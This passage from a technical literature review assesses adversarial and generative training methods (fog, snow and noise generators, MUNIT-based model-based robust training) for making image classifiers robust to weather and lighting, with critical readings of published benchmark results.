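On the generated fog, the steering angles of two networks deviated by an average of 1.81 and 1.88 radians, more than 100 degrees. After the networks were trained on such fog, the deviations fell to 0.17 and 0.20 radians. This amounts to one round of joint adversarial training, because the generator was never trained against the improved networks. The test fog came from the same generator as the training fog, so the result shows only that the networks learned to handle this generator's fog. It doesn't show that making the fog adversarial helped, because there was no comparison with networks trained on ordinary CycleGAN fog.

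### Learning the limits from paired images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the permitted changes from pairs of images that show the same scene under different conditions. Their model, a conditional variational autoencoder, has an encoder that turns each pair into a condition code and a decoder that rebuilds the second image from the first image and the code. Training also keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. After rescaling, the permitted versions of an image x are

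S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

where g is the decoder and z the code. The radius ε is just large enough to include the code of every pair in a validation set.

Wong and Kolter prove that the set of changes a well-trained model can generate contains a close match for each real change, and that random draws from this set have a bounded average error. Neither property rules out a few absurd images. They illustrate this with a function that has a narrow spike. A triangle 100 units high and 0.0002 wide has an area of only 0.01, so the average stays small even though the maximum is 100. A search for the highest loss might find such a spike, even though random sampling almost never would.

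Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 results illustrate the trade-off in choosing a radius. They trained the model on 12 kinds of simulated corruption at the highest severity level. A radius of 5 included all the defocus blur but left out fog, frost and snow, which needed longer codes. Covering everything required a radius of 28.

They then froze the decoder and trained classifiers on its images. Accuracy on corrupted test images was 90.5 percent after training on random draws from the learned set and 90.3 percent after training with a search for the hardest code, compared with 87.7 percent after training on the corrupted images themselves and 67.0 percent after standard training. Training with the search beat training on random draws only when a search also chose the test images. With codes limited to a radius of 10.2, the two scored 55.6 and 43.4 percent. Two classifiers given norm-bounded adversarial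 training, without corrupted images, scored 71.2 and 74.4 percent on the corrupted test set.

A second experiment used real changes in lighting. The Multi-Illumination dataset contains about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly on 30 held-out scenes. A radius of 7.35 covers half of the real lighting changes, and a radius of 17 covers all of them.

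| Training images | Real lighting changes | Hardest code, radius 7.35 | Hardest code, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, one lighting direction | 37.2 | 26.3 | 14.9 |
| Real, all lighting conditions | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Generated, random codes | 41.5 | 35.5 | 24.7 |
| Generated, hardest codes | 41.7 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

At the full radius, training on the hardest codes beat training on the real photographs by 8.3 points. But Wong and Kolter found that the hardest images at this radius were beginning to contain dark shadows that hid the objects, so the largest gain came where the labels were least reliable. At the smaller radius, the gain was only 1.4 points, and training on the real photographs did better by 3.5 points on real lighting changes. Someone who already has such photographs would do better to train on them directly, unless the worst case matters more than the average.

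### Diffusion models guided by outlines

Lighting suits this method well because a lamp can change while the scene stays still. It is much harder to photograph a street with the same cars and pedestrians in sun, fog and snow, and Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAWG*, consider collecting such pairs practically infeasible. They use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a video by removing the noise step by step. A depth map, a rough sketch and a detailed line drawing, all extracted from the original video, guide the process.

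The depth map fixes only the layout, so the model can still add heavy weather. The line drawing preserves objects better, but it records details as fine as tree bark and so tends to preserve the original weather too. Hu and colleagues therefore apply the line drawing only to vehicles, people, traffic lights and signs, and remove the sky from it. During training, errors on these objects count double.

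To measure the trade-off, they used one network to recognise the weather in the generated frames and another to detect the original objects.

| Guidance | Frames with recognisable weather | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map only | 100% | 0.525 |
| Line drawing only | 56% | 0.652 |
| All three maps over the whole image | 54% | 0.667 |
| All three maps, restricted by region | 96% | 0.639 |
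| The same, with double weight on objects | 95% | 0.659 |

Restricting the maps by region reduces detection accuracy only slightly and keeps nearly all the weather, but it may do this by making the weather too easy for the detector. Dense fog blurs the outline of a distant car, and a generator that must preserve every outline cannot reproduce that effect. The images would still match their labels but would leave out the conditions in which a detector most needs training.

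Hu and colleagues do not search for hard cases, but an adversary could in principle look for them by searching over the starting noise while keeping the maps fixed. It could then change the weather but not the layout of the street.

### Checking the labels

Realism and label preservation need separate tests. A convincing picture of fog may no longer show the car, while a crude one may leave it easy to recognise. Most of the checks in these papers concern realism:

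| Work | Check on realism | Check on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Ratings by 30 people | None reported |
| Machiraju and Balasubramanian | Judgements by 10 people, similarity scores | None reported |
| Marchisio and colleagues | Patterns copied from photographs | None reported |
| Wong and Kolter | Distance from real altered images | Inspection of examples |
| Hu and colleagues | Automatic weather recognition, statistical comparison with real video | Detectors scored against the original labels |

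Raters gave the adversarial rain scores similar to those of a detailed physical renderer and higher than those of four older rain datasets. In about 48 percent of judgements, participants accepted the adversarial fog images as real enough beside photographs of Zurich in fog. The researchers did not ask participants in either study to name an object or choose a steering angle.

The detector check comes closer to testing the labels. Hu and colleagues ran a detector trained on real driving scenes on their generated frames and compared its output with the original labels. The detector scored 0.338 on these frames, against 0.355 on the real frames and 0.182 on frames from a competing generator, MagicDrive-V2. So most objects were still where the labels placed them.

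This check does not work for adversarial images, because the generator is meant to make a network fail. A low score could mean that the car has disappeared or that the detector missed a visible car. A second detector helps only partly, since adversarial rain also raised the error rates of classifiers it was not designed for. People who label the altered images without seeing the originals could tell the two cases apart. They would need to label the hardest images the search finds, because a random sample could miss the few in which the object is gone.

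## What has training both networks together achieved?

Several research groups have alternated between training a classifier and training a generator, but none of their generators simulates weather. Some add noise or small pixel changes, and others recolour a photograph or distort it in ways that nobody designed by hand. The evidence on weather therefore comes from testing the trained classifiers on simulated snow, frost and fog. Joint training improved most of those scores by a few percentage points, but methods that alter the training images at random often did as well or better.

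### Small pixel changes

An early version came from Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*. At the time, a common way to attack a classifier used a fixed formula: compute how each pixel affects the loss, keep only the sign, and move every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. Lee and colleagues replaced the formula with a generator. It receives Δ, a map of how strongly each pixel affects the probability of the correct label, and outputs a change G(Δ) to add to the photograph. Its training minimises

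p(x + G(Δ)) + c·‖G(Δ)‖²,

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and c sets a price on large changes.

Suppose a change with a penalty of 0.2 cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.3. The sum of the probability and the penalty falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the generator learns to make that change. On an easier photograph, the same change might cut the probability only from 0.95 to 0.85. The sum would rise from 0.95 to 1.05, so the generator learns to leave that photograph almost unchanged. If c is too low, the changes become huge, and if it is too high, the generator makes none.

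Training alternates between the two networks, one step each. Half of the classifier's loss comes from clean photographs and half from altered ones. Lee and colleagues set the generator's learning rate at a thousandth of the classifier's and used neither stored images nor restarts. They compared this method with other training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over 50 runs.

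| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.5% | 44.3% |
| Random pixel changes | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| Fixed attack formula (better of two versions) | 78.1% | 45.7% |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network | 78.5% | 46.3% |
| Trained generator | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Trained generator and dropout | 81.6% | 50.7% |

Random changes added 0.1 points, while the generator added 2.9 and 6.1. Individual runs differed by about half a point, so chance can't explain the gap. Lee and colleagues suggest that the generator does better because it adapts the size of the change to each photograph and can exploit patterns that a fixed formula misses. They did not test these explanations separately.

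The classifier was deliberately small, which leaves more room for improvement, and it was trained without some standard aids. With random augmentation, the larger networks of Calian and colleagues reach about 96 percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, so a gain measured at 77 percent may not carry over to them. Lee and colleagues also report better resistance to pixel attacks, but they tested only single-step gradient attacks, which are weaker than multi-step ones. Training took three to four times as long as with the fixed formula. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes later attacker networks, but these also produce pixel perturbations, so they add little evidence about weather.

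### Recoloured construction machines

Baek and colleagues trained their excavator classifier against a generator that can make larger changes. The generator outputs a mask the size of the photograph and multiplies each pixel by the mask's value at that point. Shadows and dimmer lamps also scale brightness, so such masks could in principle imitate a change in lighting. But in the published examples, the masks vaguely trace the machines' outlines, and the results look like recoloured photographs. Baek and colleagues did not test the classifier in poor light or bad weather.

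Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of image size and number of training images, by 4.1 percentage points on average.

| Real training images | 32 × 32 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +7.2 | +6.9 | +4.6 |
| 240 | +2.2 | +3.5 | +2.9 |
| 480 | +1.6 | +3.6 | +4.3 |

With 120 real images, using the generator helped about as much as doubling the dataset. At 64 × 64 pixels, for example, 120 images with the generator gave 71.7 percent, compared with 70.7 percent for 240 images without it.

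The experiment does not show that the adversary caused the gain. The comparison classifier trained only on the original photographs, without even mirrored or randomly brightened copies, while the generated images tripled the other classifier's training set. Any reasonable augmentation might have helped. The validation images also influenced training, because the discriminator used them as its examples of real photographs. The generator therefore learned to make images resembling those on which Baek and colleagues later measured accuracy.

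### Adversarial Noise Training

The most thorough test of joint training is Adversarial Noise Training, by Rusak and colleagues. Its generator has only four convolutional layers and 983 weights. Its input is Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers that follow a bell curve. Each layer processes one pixel at a time, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours. The input also connects directly to the output, so the untrained generator passes the noise through almost unchanged. Training then changes the distribution of the noise, for example towards a few strong specks or many weak ones.

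Every noise pattern has the same total size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, but the generator can distribute the changes differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.1 gives the same total size as changing 1 percent of the values by 1. The total size is set to 135, which is about 89 grey levels per colour value if spread evenly over a standard ImageNet input. This is far above the usual limit of about 8, but the noise rarely makes the label wrong, because the generator doesn't receive the photograph as input and so can't target an object to erase.

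Rusak and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued for 80 epochs, or passes through the data. Each batch of 70 images contained:

- 35 clean images (50 percent)
- 21 images with noise from the current generator (30 percent)
- 14 images with noise from randomly chosen earlier generators (20 percent)

Training the classifier on noise from earlier generators guards against cycling between the two networks. Rusak and colleagues started a new generator every third of an epoch, about 240 in all. They call these restarts crucial but report no scores for training without them.

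The main baseline used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Rusak and colleagues chose this value because it gave the best results on ImageNet-C, and they matched the size of the adversarial noise to it. They also compared their method with AugMix, which randomly combines simple image operations such as rotation.

| Training | Clean images | ImageNet-C, all 15 types | ImageNet-C without the noise types |
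|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Joint training | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Joint training without earlier noise | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| Joint training, correlated noise | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

The last column matters more for weather because three of the 15 corruptions are noise, closely related to what the classifier trained on. Joint training raised average accuracy on those three from 27 to 65 percent. They make up a fifth of the benchmark but account for about 7.7 of the 11.9 points gained overall. On the other 12 corruptions, the gain over standard training falls to 5.4 points. Tuned Gaussian noise alone gains 4.8 points there, so the adversary adds 0.6. AugMix, which has no adversary, scored 2.7 points higher than joint training on those 12 corruptions.

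Even the 0.6-point gain over tuned Gaussian noise may be due to chance, since Rusak and colleagues do not report repeated runs for these scores. With the noise types excluded from the test, generators with 12, 143, 563, 983 and 1,403 weights gave 46.6, 47.2, 47.2, 47.7 and 47.0 percent. Only the 983-weight generator beat tuned Gaussian noise by more than 0.1 points. Joint training also improved a second network, DenseNet-121, from 44.0 to 46.8 percent, but the paper reports no Gaussian noise result for comparison.

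Removing the earlier noise lowered the score by 2.2 points on the full benchmark and by 1.2 points when the noise types were excluded. Both scores then fell below those of tuned Gaussian noise, which needs no generator. This is stronger evidence for using memory than Baek and colleagues' assistant generator provides, although it also rests on one published comparison.

In another variant, the classifier trained on noise drawn at random from the distributions the generators had learned. It scored 51.1 percent on the full benchmark and 47.3 percent when the noise types were excluded, almost the same as regular joint training. The classifier may therefore benefit mainly from varied noise, and little from a generator that adapts to its current weaknesses. But the generators had learned those distributions through adversarial training, so the result does not show that joint training was unnecessary.

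### Snow improved and fog did not

The set without noise still mixes weather with blur and digital faults such as heavy compression. Rusak and colleagues report scores for each corruption in the *Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*.

| Training | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33% | 38% | 46% | 68% |
| Tuned Gaussian noise | 35% | 44% | 44% | 68% |
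| Joint training, independent noise | 36% | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Joint training, correlated noise | 39% | 46% | 44% | 69% |
| AugMix | 40% | 44% | 47% | 69% |
| Stylised images | 41% | 42% | 47% | 67% |
| Joint training, correlated noise and stylised images | 48% | 52% | 55% | 68% |

The correlated version differs in one layer, which combines each pixel with its eight neighbours. This lets the generator make small blobs and streaks as well as single specks, and Rusak and colleagues attribute the higher snow score to these patterns' resemblance to snowflakes. This is plausible, especially since frost and fog did not improve further. However, the correlated version also used noise about half as large, 70 instead of 135, because a generator with more freedom fools the classifier more easily. It also did slightly worse than the independent version overall on corruptions outside the noise group.

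Accuracy on foggy images fell by about two points with all three kinds of noise. Simulated fog lays smooth, cloud-like patches over large areas, and neither generator could produce anything wider than three pixels. Loss of contrast alone can't explain the drop, since joint training with independent noise raised accuracy on the benchmark's low-contrast images from 39 to 43 percent. The drop was small compared with that from norm-bounded adversarial training, which cut accuracy on foggy images from 46 to 6 percent on the same type of network.

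The best weather scores came from combining correlated noise with stylised images, which are photographs that a program repaints with the textures of artworks. The combination scored 55 percent on fog, compared with 44 percent for correlated noise alone and 47 percent for stylised images alone, but it reduced accuracy on clean images by two points. Noise and repainting both disturb fine texture, which may make the classifier rely on shapes that remain visible in bad weather, but this comparison does not test that explanation.

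On MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with simulated corruptions, training with Gaussian noise and joint training each raised average accuracy from 86.9 to 92.4 percent and fog accuracy from 50 to 91 percent. Noise training can thus help greatly with fog when the task is to recognise bold white strokes on black, but the adversary brought no further gain on this dataset.

Joint training had its clearest advantage against new adversarial noise. Rusak and colleagues trained four new generators against each finished classifier and measured how large the noise had to be, on average, to make the classifier mislabel half of the test images. The average size was 15.7 for the standard network, 31.8 after training with tuned Gaussian noise and 95.4 after joint training. Joint training therefore tripled the resistance to worst-case noise compared with Gaussian training, but it barely changed the average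 score on blur, weather and digital faults.

### Distorting the weights of image-processing networks

Calian and colleagues' method, AdversarialAugment, searches for harmful changes to the weights of an image-processing network. These changes can alter a picture's colours, edges and textures, so the method covers a wider range of alterations than noise alone. They used four such networks. One fills in missing parts of pictures, one (EDSR) sharpens low-resolution images, and the other two compress images and rebuild them. If an altered photograph's structural similarity to the original is too low, the program weakens the changes.

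Calian and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training can reach zero error on real corruptions. Under the same conditions, they also prove convergence for an idealised version of DeepAugment, which distorts the weights of two image-processing networks at random using hand-written rules. The proof for adversarial training therefore does not show that an adversary is better than random changes.

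They also checked one of those conditions, that the permitted changes cover the corruptions. For 640 pairs of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they searched for weight changes that would turn the clean image into the corrupted one. The sharpening network and one of the compression networks reproduced most corruptions well, with average structural similarities of 0.91 and 0.84, but neither could reproduce snow or brightness well. The search only discouraged large weight changes, whereas training caps their size, so the changes allowed in training may cover the corruptions even less well.

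Calian and colleagues tested the trained classifiers on ImageNet-C and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10. Lower numbers in the table are better. The overall ImageNet-C score is the mean corruption error, on which AlexNet scores 100, and the other columns give plain error rates. AdversarialAugment used only the sharpening network on CIFAR-10 and all four networks on ImageNet.

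| Training | CIFAR-10-C, overall | CIFAR-10-C, weather | ImageNet-C, overall | ImageNet-C, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.4 | 19.8 | 82.4 | 53.1 |
| AdversarialAugment | 15.5 | 10.8 | 75.0 | 47.1 |
| AugMix | 12.3 | 7.6 | 77.1 | 48.6 |
| DeepAugment | 11.9 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 47.7 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0 | 6.8 | 70.1 | 44.7 |
| All three | 7.8 | 7.3 | 62.9 | 44.9 |

Used alone, AdversarialAugment nearly halved the weather error on CIFAR-10-C and lowered it by six points on ImageNet-C. DeepAugment, its closest random counterpart, had a slightly lower weather error on CIFAR-10-C and a slightly higher one on ImageNet-C. Its overall scores were better than AdversarialAugment's on both benchmarks.

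Adding AdversarialAugment to the two random methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, produced the best overall scores. The weather error rose a little on both benchmarks, however, so the addition would not help someone who cares only about snow, frost and fog. The seven-point improvement on ImageNet-C came mostly from digital faults, where the error fell from 59.1 to 44.3 percent. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 71.6 to 69.3 percent, compared with 74.9 percent after standard training.

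The choice of network can matter more than the search. On CIFAR-10-C, the two compression networks raised the weather error from 19.8 percent to 28.1 percent with one and 31.7 percent with the other. Both blur their output, and a little blur removes much of the object in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The same two networks were among the four that together gave good results on ImageNet-C, where the images are larger.

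The gains were larger against pixel attacks, although the method never trains on them. When an attacker could change each colour value on CIFAR-10 by one grey level, accuracy was 17.4 percent after standard training and 72.4 percent after training with the sharpening network. Like the noise experiments, this suggests that adversarial training improves worst-case behaviour more than it improves average accuracy in weather. Training takes longer, however, because every photograph needs several forward and backward passes through two networks, whereas DeepAugment can prepare its images in advance.

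### A new network for every batch

*Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the adversary even more freedom. For each batch, the adversary starts from new random weights instead of a trained image-processing network, and trains for a fixed number of steps to raise the classifier's error. The classifier then learns from both the clean and the transformed images, with an additional loss term that penalises differences between its predictions on the two. Resetting the adversary prevents it from settling on one transformation for the whole of training, but also prevents it from accumulating information about the classifier's weaknesses.

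The experiments test domain generalisation, in which a classifier trains on one kind of image and must recognise the same classes in other kinds. One benchmark, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the other tests used everyday objects and digits. Moving from photographs to sketches changes images more than light rain does, but in a different way. A sketch keeps an object's outline and discards its texture, whereas dense fog weakens the outline too. Success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would perform in fog or at night.

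### Recent weather generators

One search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains the weights of a weather or lighting generator together with a classifier, but it could have missed some. The related work it found generates the weather first and then trains a detector, so the detector's errors don't affect the generator's training.

*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) uses a diffusion model that edits photographs according to written instructions, in this case to add fog, night, rain or snow. The study tested detectors on CARLA, a driving simulator, and on real photographs from BDD100K and ACDC. On the real photographs, Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels them, benefited most. The study suggests that YOLO detectors, which do both in one pass, may need more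 specialised training, but it does not test whether an adversary would provide it.

*WeatherGen* (2025) does the same for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its generator produces the scattered and missing points that bad weather causes. Frames with generated weather replaced 256 randomly chosen frames out of 3,469 clear-weather ones, and the detector was then tested on real recordings of dense fog, heavy snow and rain. The test compared *WeatherGen* with older weather simulations, again without a search for hard cases.

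Machiraju and Balasubramanian came closer with their adversarial fog, but they stopped after one round. The computation required probably discourages full joint training, because updating a diffusion model's weights directly means backpropagating the detector's loss through every step of image generation. Updates that raise the classifier's loss can also overwrite what the generator has learned about how fog looks. A discriminator trained alongside could keep the fog realistic, but then three networks would have to stay in balance. Freezing the generator and searching only its condition code avoids both problems.

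## What does searching a fixed weather generator achieve?

Robey and colleagues freeze their weather generator and then train the classifier on its images, with or without searching for the hardest ones. In the most severe simulated snow, haze and rain, their classifiers scored 8 to 23 percentage points higher than ordinary ones. Most of this gain probably comes from the generated images rather than the search, since random condition codes did about as well as searched ones in the tests that compared them.

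### Learning how snow looks

The generator is a translation network called MUNIT, short for Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation. It learns from two collections of photographs, such as traffic signs in clear weather and traffic signs in snow. Nobody has to label either collection or photograph the same sign twice. Training looks for generator weights φ that solve

min over φ of d( P_snow, distribution of G_φ(x, z) ),

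where P_snow is the distribution of the snowy photographs, x is a random clear photograph, z is a random condition code and d measures how far apart two distributions are.

MUNIT approximates this with an encoder, a decoder and a discriminator for each collection. The encoder splits a photograph into a content code, which should describe the scene, and a style code, which should describe the conditions. To add snow, the program does the following:

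1. It encodes a clear photograph and keeps only the content code.
2. It draws a random style code for snow, which serves as the condition code z.
3. It passes both codes to the decoder for snowy images.

The training loss has four terms, with the weights that Robey and colleagues chose:

L = L_GAN + 10·L_image + L_content + L_style.

L_GAN comes from the discriminators and rewards realistic images. L_image is the difference between a photograph and the version rebuilt from its own two codes. For the last two terms, the program encodes the translated image and compares the resulting codes with the ones that produced it. L_style discourages mode collapse because the encoder could not recover z from the image if the generator ignored it.

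Like CycleGAN, MUNIT has no loss term that checks the label. If the snowy photographs contained more stop signs than the clear ones, MUNIT could match the two distributions by turning some of the other signs into stop signs. The content term discourages this but can't rule it out.

The condition code has two numbers for small images of digits and eight for larger images. The paper gives the range of each number as 0 to 1 in one passage, but as −1 to 1 for all experiments in another. MUNIT trains on numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. About 68 percent of these numbers lie between −1 and 1, so all eight fall in that range in only about 5 percent of draws. Limiting the code to that range therefore excludes many conditions that MUNIT learned to produce. It may also exclude some useless images, such as the dark shadows that Wong and Kolter found when they searched a wide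 range of codes.

### Three ways to choose the code

Once the generator is frozen, each training step begins with a batch of labelled clear photographs. Robey and colleagues compare three procedures for choosing the codes:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random codes for each photograph and trains the classifier on all k results.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws one random code for each photograph and adds up the losses over the batch. It repeats this k times and trains on the set of codes with the highest total.
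- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts every code at zero and takes k gradient steps that raise the loss. If a number leaves the permitted range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit.

MDA is random weather augmentation, while MRT and MAT search a fixed generator. Only MAT needs the generator to be differentiable. All three methods also train on the clear photographs, with λ = 1. Unless stated otherwise, k is 3 for MDA and 10 for MRT and MAT.

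MRT may search less thoroughly than its description suggests. The paper's text describes picking the worst code for each photograph, but its pseudocode compares total losses for whole batches, in which hard and easy draws largely cancel out. Suppose a photograph's loss varies between codes roughly along a bell curve with standard deviation s. The worst of ten draws then gives a loss about 1.5s above the average. Keeping the worst of ten draws for a whole batch of 64 instead gives a loss per photograph only about 0.2s above the average. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, MRT was close to random augmentation.

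The loss is also an imperfect measure of errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) makes this point about norm-bounded attacks. Suppose heavier snow lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.01 to 0.001. The loss rises by 2.3, but the classifier was already wrong. With two classes, lowering the probability from 0.55 to 0.45 causes a new error, yet the loss rises by only 0.2. A search for the highest total loss would choose the first change. Robey proposes an adversary that targets errors more directly, but leaves its use on weather and other distribution shifts to future work.

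To test the effect of k, Robey and colleagues trained classifiers on dark images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and measured their accuracy on bright ones.

| k | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.7% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 82.6% | 75.7% |
| 20 | 80.3% | 83.2% | 79.9% |
| 50 | 79.7% | 82.5% | 76.3% |

With k = 1, MDA and MRT are the same procedure, so the half-point difference between them is due to chance. MRT gained at most 2 points from more draws, which fits a weak search. MAT did worse with more gradient steps, though not steadily. Robey and colleagues suggest that this is because more steps find more challenging conditions. Another possible explanation is that gradient steps push most codes to the limits of their range, so the classifier sees only a few extreme conditions.

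### The CURE-TSR traffic signs

Most of the weather experiments use *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a dataset of cropped images of traffic signs. It has 14 types of sign and 12 kinds of difficulty, including rain, snow, haze, darkness and a dirty lens. Each difficulty has five severity levels, and level 0 is the unaltered image. The dataset contains about 2.2 million images, the smallest 3 by 7 pixels. Some come from video filmed from a van in Belgium and the rest from a game engine.

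Temel and colleagues added the difficulties afterwards with the visual effects program Adobe After Effects. Their rain is made of particles spread over the whole scene, which hide much of it even at level 1. For haze, they combined a partly transparent gradient with blur and changes to exposure, brightness and contrast. They positioned the gradient by hand in every frame to suggest depth, but didn't measure the distance to each object, which the fog equation requires.

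Simulated darkness was much easier for classifiers than real darkness is likely to be. Accuracy fell by a few percent at most, and Temel and colleagues attribute the small drop to a preprocessing step that standardises each image's brightness. This step can undo most of the darkening applied to a daytime video, but it can't remove the photon noise in a real night photograph.

The dataset also has fewer scenes than its size suggests. According to Temel and colleagues, the real sign images come from 49 video sequences. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports 2,989 videos in the real-video part of a companion dataset, which matches 49 sequences with 61 versions each (one original and 60 altered, from 12 difficulties at five levels). About 30 percent of the sequences supply the test images, so thousands of test images show signs from only about 15 sequences.

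### Weather harsher than the generator's examples

Photographs of light snow are easier to collect than photographs of a blizzard. Robey and colleagues therefore tested whether a generator that had learned from mild weather could prepare a classifier for severe weather. They trained the generator, MUNIT, on unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2, then used MRT to train a small convolutional network on labelled level-0 images. Two comparison networks trained on labelled images from both levels, one with ordinary training and one with norm-bounded adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of all three classifiers on levels that none of the networks had trained on.

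| Weather | Level | Ordinary, with labelled level 2 | Norm-bounded, with labelled level 2 | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 3 | 86.5% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| Snow | 4 | 74.8% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| Snow | 5 | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 3 | 55.2% | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| Haze | 4 | 54.0% | 63.1% | 79.1% |
| Haze | 5 | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Rain | 3 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| Rain | 4 | 71.7% | 66.4% | 78.7% |
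| Rain | 5 | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

MRT scored highest in every row, even though its classifier had no labelled images of bad weather. As severity increases, its advantage over ordinary training grows for snow, shrinks from 29 to 23 points for haze, and stays at 7 to 8 points for rain. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that MRT's advantage grows with severity therefore holds only for snow in this comparison.

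The ordinary network's haze scores are suspiciously low. It scored only 55.2 percent on level-3 haze after training on labelled level-2 haze. In another of the paper's experiments, a network never trained on haze scored 57.2 percent on hazy images, although the severity may have differed. The labelled images may have helped very little, or the network may have been poorly trained.

Temel and colleagues also found little benefit from labelled bad-weather images. Adding altered versions of 20 clear images of each sign type, all already in the training set, lowered average accuracy by 0.45 points. Adding altered images from the game engine, which showed new scenes, raised the average for each of the seven recognition methods by 0.2 to 2.9 points. This suggests that variety matters. A generator provides variety by drawing new conditions each time a photograph comes up in training, whereas a stored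 level-2 image never changes.

Robey and colleagues do not show that the generator produced anything harsher than level 2. They also report no MDA scores for this test, so we can't tell from it whether the search for hard codes contributed. Robey's thesis, which summarizes this work, reports a maximum gain of 15 points on the harsher CURE-TSR weather, less than the gain on haze in this test.

### Known conditions

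In another set of tests, the generator learned from unlabelled images of the test condition, none of which were used in the test itself. The classifier again had labels only for images without that condition.

| Change from training to test | Ordinary | Norm-bounded | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
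| German traffic signs, dark to bright | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| German traffic signs, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Averaged over the seven tests, MDA gained 19.5 points over ordinary training, MRT 20.4 and MAT 15.2. Random codes thus brought nearly all of the benefit. The individual scores are not very stable, however. For house numbers going from dark to bright, MRT with k = 10 scored 70.9 percent here and 82.6 percent in the earlier table, while MAT scored 52.2 and 75.7 percent. The paper does not explain these gaps, which are far larger than the differences between the procedures' average gains.

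Only the house numbers and German signs in these experiments have real variation. Robey and colleagues sorted existing photographs by average pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. For the signs, "dark" means below 40 and "bright" means above 170. The classifier learns from dark images and is tested on bright ones, which is the reverse of what night driving requires. Temel and colleagues note that the German signs were filmed in daytime, so the dark images probably show shade or underexposure rather than night.

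Larger photographs gave similar gains. Robey and colleagues trained generators on ten ImageNet classes and their corrupted versions from ImageNet-C. They then used the generators to train ResNet-50 classifiers on 50 other classes, and tested the classifiers on the same corruption.

| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9% | 1.1% | 31.1% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |
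| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.6% | 53.0% |

AugMix's scores on snow and brightness are below the 2 percent expected from guessing among 50 classes, so something probably went wrong in those runs. Rusak and colleagues found that AugMix scored 40 percent on snow with 1,000 classes. On fog, where AugMix worked normally, it beat MDA without training on any foggy images.

### Combined conditions

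A car may meet snow and glare at the same time, but few datasets contain both. Robey and colleagues trained a separate generator for each condition and applied one to the other's output:

G(x, z) = G₁( G₂(x, z), z ).

They trained classifiers on images that lacked one or both of the conditions and tested them on images with both.

| Images | Combined conditions | Ordinary | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
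| House numbers | Bright, high contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | Bright, low contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | Bright, snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet | Bright, fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet | Low contrast, fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

The combinations with snow and fog use the mildest severity level, so they are weak evidence about driving in heavy snow with glare. The experiment also doesn't include a classifier trained with the two generators separately. Such a classifier might do just as well, which would make combining the generators unnecessary.

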